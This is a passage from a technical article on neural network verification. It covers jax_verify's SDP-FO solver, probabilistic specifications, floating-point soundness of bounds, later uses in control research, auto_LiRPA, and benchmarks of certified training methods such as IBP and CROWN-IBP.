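For a whole network, the solver weights each constraint by a non-negative number, called a *multiplier*, and adds it to the objective so that a satisfied constraint never lowers the total. The maximum of this total is an upper bound on the true maximum for any choice of multipliers, so the solver can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. Better multipliers make the bound tighter.

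That maximum is hard to compute, so Dathathri and colleagues bound it with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the constraints. Standard semidefinite solvers would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. SDP-FO (FO stands for "first-order") never stores the matrix. It finds the eigenvector with the Lanczos method, which only needs the products of the matrix with a series of vectors. JAX can compute each product with about as much computation as a few passes through the network. A subgradient step, the equivalent of a gradient step for functions with kinks, then improves the multipliers. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of activations.

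Lanczos is approximate, and its errors overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which makes the bound look better than it is. Dathathri and colleagues therefore computed every final bound with a full eigendecomposition, which took five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos iteration. According to jax_verify's *SDP Verification* documentation, the solver also computes the final bound this way by default, but the underlying function `dual_fun` defaults to Lanczos. Users who call `dual_fun` directly have to set `exact=True` to get a guarantee.

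Dathathri and colleagues tested 500 images per network. In the table, "Adv" means adversarial training and "Mix" means a mixture of ordinary and adversarial training. The radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD attack | Verified, SDP-FO | Verified, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, Adv | 98.4% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
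| MNIST, convolutional, Adv | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, Mix | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, Adv | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the PGD and SDP-FO columns. The linear program proves almost nothing about the convolutional networks, so most of the improvement comes from the quadratic constraints. But the gap between SDP-FO and PGD widens from 13 points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network to 31 on the larger one, and Dathathri and colleagues saw it grow further with network size in preliminary experiments. Verifying a convolutional network could also take three hours of GPU time per instance.

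Training for verification still gave the stronger guarantee at this radius. The CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a verified accuracy of about 54%, compared with 47.8% for SDP-FO's best result. SDP-FO is for people who can't retrain, or who need a property that the training did not target. One such property, which is quadratic, is that small changes to an image generator's internal code do not spoil the picture it reconstructs. SDP-FO verified this at radii about 50 times as large as IBP could.

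### Specifications about probabilities

Some networks give random outputs. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution, and Monte Carlo dropout switches units off at random. Users average the outputs over many draws, so the useful guarantees are about the average output. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) verify, for example, that the network's average confidence in every label stays below a threshold on an image unlike the training data, even if noise alters the image.

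The unknowns in such a problem are probability distributions, one for each layer, and each must follow from the one before. This requires a constraint for every value a layer can output, so the multiplier becomes a function λ of that value. Adding the weighted constraints to the objective splits the problem into a separate maximisation for each layer, and the sum of the results is a valid upper bound for any choice of functions. When the specification concerns an average, the best λ for a layer is the expected final score given that layer's output. This choice makes the bound exact, but computing it is as hard as solving the original problem.

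Berrada and colleagues therefore restrict λ to simple families of functions. On ordinary networks, linear functions give the same bound as the triangle relaxation, and quadratic functions with a suitable grouping of layers give the same bound as the semidefinite relaxation.

The paper's worked example contains a mistake, though it doesn't affect the theorem. A variable X0 has mean 0 and variance 1 and lies in [−1, 1]. X1 is normal with centre X0² and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1], and the task is to find an upper bound on the average of exp(−X1). Ignoring the probabilities gives a bound of 1, and the paper's linear multiplier gives 0.37. But the paper's calculation uses X0² as the average of X1, which is wrong after truncation. X0 must be −1 or 1 to meet the conditions, so the centre is 1, the truncated average is about 0.54, and the true answer is about 0.61, which is above 0.37. With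 the correct average, the same method gives a valid bound of about 0.66, which still improves on 1.

In the experiments, the method certified 74.6% of 500 MNIST images for one Bayesian network, up from 60.2% with bound propagation, but took almost nine minutes longer. For detecting unfamiliar images, Berrada and colleagues report a guaranteed minimum AUC, a ranking score on which random guessing gets 50%. On their largest dropout network, this minimum rose from 0% to 29.5%, which is still worse than random guessing. On a small MNIST network, it rose from 55.4% to 65.0%.

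Richer multipliers gave stronger guarantees when the noise was random. Linear multipliers, which use only the noise's average, gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.6%. Adding an exponential term, which also accounts for the tails, raised it to 23.2%. The method requires bounded distributions, so the guarantees for Bayesian networks apply to versions whose weights are cut off at three standard deviations.

### Is a floating-point bound a proof?

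The rounding problem from the first section applies to jax_verify, because its interval code uses ordinary JAX addition and subtraction and does not round its bounds outwards. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how large the rounding error in a single sum can be. In double precision with rounding down, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 cannot be represented exactly and is rounded to 2⁵³. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1.

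A verifier can be written carefully enough to control its own rounding, but the network also rounds when it runs. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers are wrong to bound the full-precision network when users run a rounded one. The rounded results may also vary between runs, which *TAO* (2025) attributes to the order of additions, the merging of operations and scheduling.

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Yi-Nung Tsao and Pierre Talbot tested whether five verifiers give wrong answers in practice. They used nine networks with one hidden layer each and switched off the attacks that normally look for counterexamples first. Three of the verifiers found counterexamples for two of the networks, but α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier based on CROWN, declared both safe when run on a CPU and one of them safe when run on a GPU. The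 GPU version of another verifier, PyRAT, also declared both safe. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, but their test is too small to distinguish rounding errors from programming errors. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in a 2025 competition, where its attacks were on.

Their own solver, JET, rounds outwards on GPUs as well as CPUs. It made no errors, but it settled only those two networks, both by finding counterexamples. It proved none safe within five minutes. PyRAT's CPU mode, which also rounds outwards, proved one safe.

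TorchLean's *Verification* guide describes another approach, which runs IBP and CROWN inside the proof assistant Lean. TorchLean models 32-bit arithmetic explicitly and labels each part of a result as proved, checked or assumed. An outside program may search for good CROWN slopes, and Lean then recomputes the bounds from them. The correctness of the GPU code remains an assumption.

A bound from jax_verify is therefore strong evidence about an idealised network, but not a strict proof about the deployed one. SDP-FO and the functional Lagrangian would suit a stricter check because any valid multipliers give a sound bound. The long search for multipliers can therefore tolerate rounding errors, and only the final evaluation needs rigorous arithmetic.

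### Releases and archiving

Version 1.0 of *jax_verify* is on PyPI, Python's package index. According to the README, users can install this stable version or clone the repository for the latest code. The stable documentation covers bound propagation, the triangle linear program and SDP-FO. DeepMind later added the functional Lagrangian to the README, which also lists forward linear bounds and the mixed-integer encoding. Source files have 2023 copyright notices, so DeepMind was still maintaining the code then.

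The owner archived the *jax_verify* repository on 21 October 2024, according to a mirror of its GitHub page, which shows 16 commits and three contributors. Anyone can still copy the code under its Apache 2.0 licence, but the README's request for new verification techniques is out of date because an archived repository is read-only. The example in JAX's guide to writing custom interpreters relies on internal interfaces that, according to the guide, may break at any time. Code that processes primitives in this way needs repairs when JAX changes, so users of the archived library may have to install an older version of JAX.

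## How outside researchers used the code, the trained networks and the methods

Almost no one outside DeepMind contributed to the two repositories, but outside researchers could still download the trained networks, import the code, or reimplement the methods in another framework. Many papers cite the libraries only as related work, so a citation alone doesn't prove that a paper used the networks, code or methods.

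### A certified network that disagrees with people

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a CROWN-IBP network that Zhang and colleagues had trained on MNIST. For 87% of the test images, the network provably keeps its original, correct label under any perturbation of radius 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried to alter the images so that a different label became correct.

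A radius of 0.4 is easily large enough for that. A white pixel in a pen stroke can fall from 1 to 0.6 and a black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. At 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey.

For each of 100 random test digits, a program looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that kept the changes within the allowed radius. Forty people then labeled a mix of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit. At radius 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%.

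The network kept the original label on 96% of the program's images and agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images it agreed with people on 12%. A network that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, since people changed theirs on 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

The proof still correctly shows that c·z + d ≤ 0 throughout the box around an image, where c comes from the label of the unaltered image. The specification treats that label as correct for every image in the box, but at a radius of 0.4 it often isn't. If a certified box contains an image that people read as a different digit, the network is guaranteed to misclassify that image.

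The problem also exists at 0.3, the radius of DeepMind's best-known MNIST checkpoints. At that radius, the program's edits changed the label people gave to 21% of images, and the human editor's edits changed it for 26%. On the images where the program succeeded, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network with PGD adversarial training never agreed with them. Tramèr and colleagues found that even adversarial training at radii below 0.1 made networks worse on such images, so choosing a cautious radius reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The pixel distance is also hard to replace. A distance that always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits would already solve the classification task, because one could give any image the label of its nearest labeled neighbour.

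It isn't clear that the network came from DeepMind's repository. Zhang and colleagues' trained networks were available in both a TensorFlow and a PyTorch repository, and Tramèr and colleagues say only that they ran "their pre-trained model".

### jax_verify in control research

The clearest documented use of jax_verify as a library is in control engineering. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) trained neural networks to steer machines and proved that the machines stay within safe limits forever. They needed a *forward invariant* set, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside, under any permitted disturbance.

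One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. A cart has position p and velocity v, and the controller applies a force that changes v at the rate −2p − 3v. The box with p and v both in [−1, 1] is not invariant, because at the corner (1, 1) the cart is at its position limit and still moving outwards, and no force can stop it instantly. Also requiring p + v to lie in [−1, 1] removes that corner. On the side p = 1, v is now at most 0, so the cart isn't moving outwards. On the side v = 1, p lies between −1 and 0, so the velocity falls at a rate of at least 1. On the side p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate v − 2p − 3v = −2. The opposite sides behave the same way, so a cart that starts in this smaller region never leaves it.

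A neural controller has no simple formula for the force, but CROWN bounds the force above and below with linear functions of the state. These bounds reflect that the force pushes back harder as the cart moves further out, while IBP would give only a range of possible forces. Harapanahalli and Coogan computed the bounds with jax_verify and their own toolbox, immrax, and added a penalty to the training loss wherever the bounds allowed the system to cross a side.

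Harapanahalli and Coogan trained a controller for a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, with every physical parameter uncertain by 2%. Training took 11.4 seconds after 139 seconds of compilation. FI-ODE, the only earlier method they knew of for this task, took 2,758 seconds, but it gave a much stronger guarantee, certifying a safe set with about 100 times the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because their method fixes the shape of the set in advance, whereas FI-ODE can adjust it during training. Their method did scale well, certifying a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables after about 25 minutes of compilation and training.

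immrax itself is a weaker case. It computes the range of states that a system can reach, and like jax_verify it traces a JAX function and replaces each primitive with a bounding rule. But Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, discuss jax_verify mainly to explain why they built something else. They found it limited to the functions that neural networks use, whereas a vehicle model also needs sines and cosines. Users also had to convert its interval objects by hand before and after compiling a function. immrax has its own interval type, which JAX handles like any other data. Its interval code does not control rounding errors either. The immrax documentation lists CROWN and Fast-Lin functions for neural controllers without saying whose code they run.

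Other evidence of use is weaker. A copy of *jax_verify* under the GitHub account mnmueller has six commits and no stated purpose of its own. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) cite both jax_verify and its PyTorch rival auto_LiRPA as libraries that can do the required calculations, but don't say which one they used.

Chaudhury and colleagues showed that the idea behind certified training carries over well to control. They used CROWN to bound where a vehicle could be at each time step, and penalised large bounds during training. A controller trained with a strong penalty drove almost identically to one trained with a weak penalty, but its bounds were much tighter. As with IBP-trained image classifiers, training made the system easier to verify with a method that needs little computation. They also trained a controller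 for a six-variable drone model, and the bounds on the drone's position stayed clear of the obstacles for all 20 time steps.

Other control research has used auto_LiRPA where it might have used jax_verify. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses auto_LiRPA even for plain IBP, to check neural networks that serve as safety proofs for randomly disturbed systems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial for control engineers on α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on auto_LiRPA.

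### Rebuilding the methods in other frameworks

IBP needs so little code that people could rewrite it instead of importing DeepMind's version. In autumn 2019, soskek published *Interval Bound Propagation*, a version for Chainer, another machine-learning framework. It covers only MNIST with the small and medium networks, links to DeepMind's TensorFlow code as the original, and adds pictures of how far the bounds spread at each layer. Development stopped after two months.

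In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues (2020) kept Gowal and colleagues' three architectures and loss, but added a penalty on the width of the bounds at every layer. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their verified error was more than 20 percentage points below that of ordinary IBP. This was early in a long training schedule, so it shows faster training but doesn't establish a better final result. The penalty also made training more stable. On MNIST, when they raised ε 2.5 times faster than Gowal and colleagues had, training converged with the penalty but not with ordinary IBP.

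The most important reimplementation is auto_LiRPA, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for PyTorch, the framework most researchers in this field now use. Like jax_verify, it takes an ordinary network, walks through its operations and derives bounds automatically. The auto_LiRPA documentation and the README of *jax_verify* list these methods:

| Method | jax_verify | auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
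| IBP, CROWN, CROWN-IBP, forward linear bounds | yes | yes |
| Linear program and mixed-integer encoding | yes | yes |
| Non-convex solver for the triangle relaxation | yes | no |
| SDP-FO and functional Lagrangian | yes | no |
| CROWN with optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | no | yes |
| CROWN with branch-and-bound splits (β-CROWN, GenBaB) | no | yes |
| CROWN with cutting planes (GCP-CROWN) | no | yes |
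| CROWN with constraints on the output (INVPROP) | no | yes |

The two libraries share a base, but DeepMind added tighter relaxations, such as SDP-FO, that need a long optimisation for each bound, while the auto_LiRPA developers kept the fast backward pass and improved it. For instance, α-CROWN optimises the slope α of each lower line, whereas CROWN sets it by a fixed rule. In the running example, this raises the lower bound from −2 to 0. The upper bound stays at 3 because it depends only on the upper lines. Lowering it requires branch and bound, which β-CROWN does by carrying the assumed signs of the split units into the backward pass.

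DeepMind's library has been read-only since 2024, while the README for Verified Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* has been updated to report that α,β-CROWN won the 2025 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Zhang and colleagues had left open why training with loose IBP bounds beats training with tighter ones. To study this, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with different bounds at a radius of 0.3. They measured tightness on an ordinary network by plotting the share of images each method certifies against the radius and taking the area under the curve, which is larger for tighter bounds.

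| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound produced the best network. Jovanović and colleagues proved that tightness itself can't be the cause. If one bound is always tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter bound certify at least as many images as the best possible weights for the looser one. Training must therefore be failing to find the best weights for the tighter bound, and they propose two reasons.

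One problem is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN switches the slope of a unit's lower line from 0 to 1 as soon as the unit's upper limit u reaches |l|, where l is its lower limit. If the limits are −1 and 0.99, the line is flat and the lower bound is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper limit to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. Gradients describe only the near side of such a jump, so the optimiser can't take the jump into account. Symbolic intervals have a similar problem, because they keep an exact formula for a unit while its sign is certain and replace it with a box as soon as it isn't. IBP's limits always change continuously with the weights.

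The other is sensitivity. Some bounds depend on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way, which makes each gradient step less reliable. Fast-Lin has no jumps, so sensitivity explains its poor result.

Jovanović and colleagues' experiments across several datasets and architectures support this account, though they don't rule out other causes. Attempts to fix one property of a bound often made another worse, which helps explain why later researchers mostly improved training with IBP instead of replacing it.

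### Shorter training

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, asked why IBP needs such a slow increase in ε. They traced part of the problem to the random weights at the start of training. By IBP's rule r → |W|r, and because a ReLU halves the width of a box on average at the start, each layer multiplies the width by about

(n/2)·E|W|

where n is the number of inputs to each unit and E|W| is the average size of a weight. With a standard choice of starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. A few such layers make the bounds useless. Shi and colleagues instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

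To reduce the number of units that IBP training leaves dead, Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation to every layer. This recentres and rescales the inputs to each unit. They also added penalties during the warm-up to keep the bounds stable and to balance active and inactive units.

With these changes, IBP reached a verified error of 65.03% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network needed 3,200 passes to reach 66.94%. Shi and colleagues reported that their method took 20 to 60 times less computation to train overall than the best earlier methods on the same architecture.

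### How tuned IBP compares with newer methods

Papers that introduce a new training method usually compare it with old published figures for IBP. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) instead retrained the main methods with one architecture and careful tuning, then checked the networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier. They included Shi and colleagues' improvements to IBP and fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation.

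The strongest newer method overall is MTL-IBP, whose loss is a weighted average of the loss on a PGD attack and the IBP loss. This average is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but that doesn't affect the certificates, because the verifier produces them after training. Gowal and colleagues' unpublished extra loss term for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a similar mixture.

| Test set and radius | IBP, ordinary accuracy | IBP, verified | MTL-IBP, ordinary accuracy | MTL-IBP, verified |
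|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87% | 98.26% | 99.18% | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.74% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

At the larger radii, IBP's verified accuracy is now almost as high as MTL-IBP's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the difference is 13 images out of 10,000, although MTL-IBP still classifies nearly 6% more of the unperturbed images correctly. When Zhang and colleagues reran plain IBP at this radius, it reached a verified accuracy of about 27%, so a better architecture, starting weights and tuning added about 8 points, far more than changing the method did.

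The newer methods are clearly better at small radii, by more than 8 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Mao and colleagues connect this to how strongly each method tightens the network's interval bounds. At small radii, the networks with the loosest interval bounds had the highest verified accuracy, because a branch-and-bound verifier can prove robustness without tight intervals. They found no such clear pattern at large radii.

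CROWN-IBP did not consistently keep its advantage over IBP. After tuning, it was ahead by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 2 points on TinyImageNet, but nearly 3 points behind on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Certified training methods also tend to fail on the same images. For 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the verifier could not certify robustness at a perturbation radius of 0.3 for a network from any of six methods. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be about zero.

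IBP may also be useful to people who don't need a certificate. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) compared networks by their accuracy under strong attacks, where adversarial training normally does best. On CIFAR-10 at large perturbation radii, with shallower networks and longer training, pure IBP beat adversarial training with ten PGD steps. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the two were about equal under attack at 8/255, with accuracies of 35.48% for IBP and 35.93% for PGD training. The PGD-trained network classified more unperturbed images correctly, 78.71% against 48.51% for IBP, but the verifier could certify almost none of the PGD-trained network's answers.
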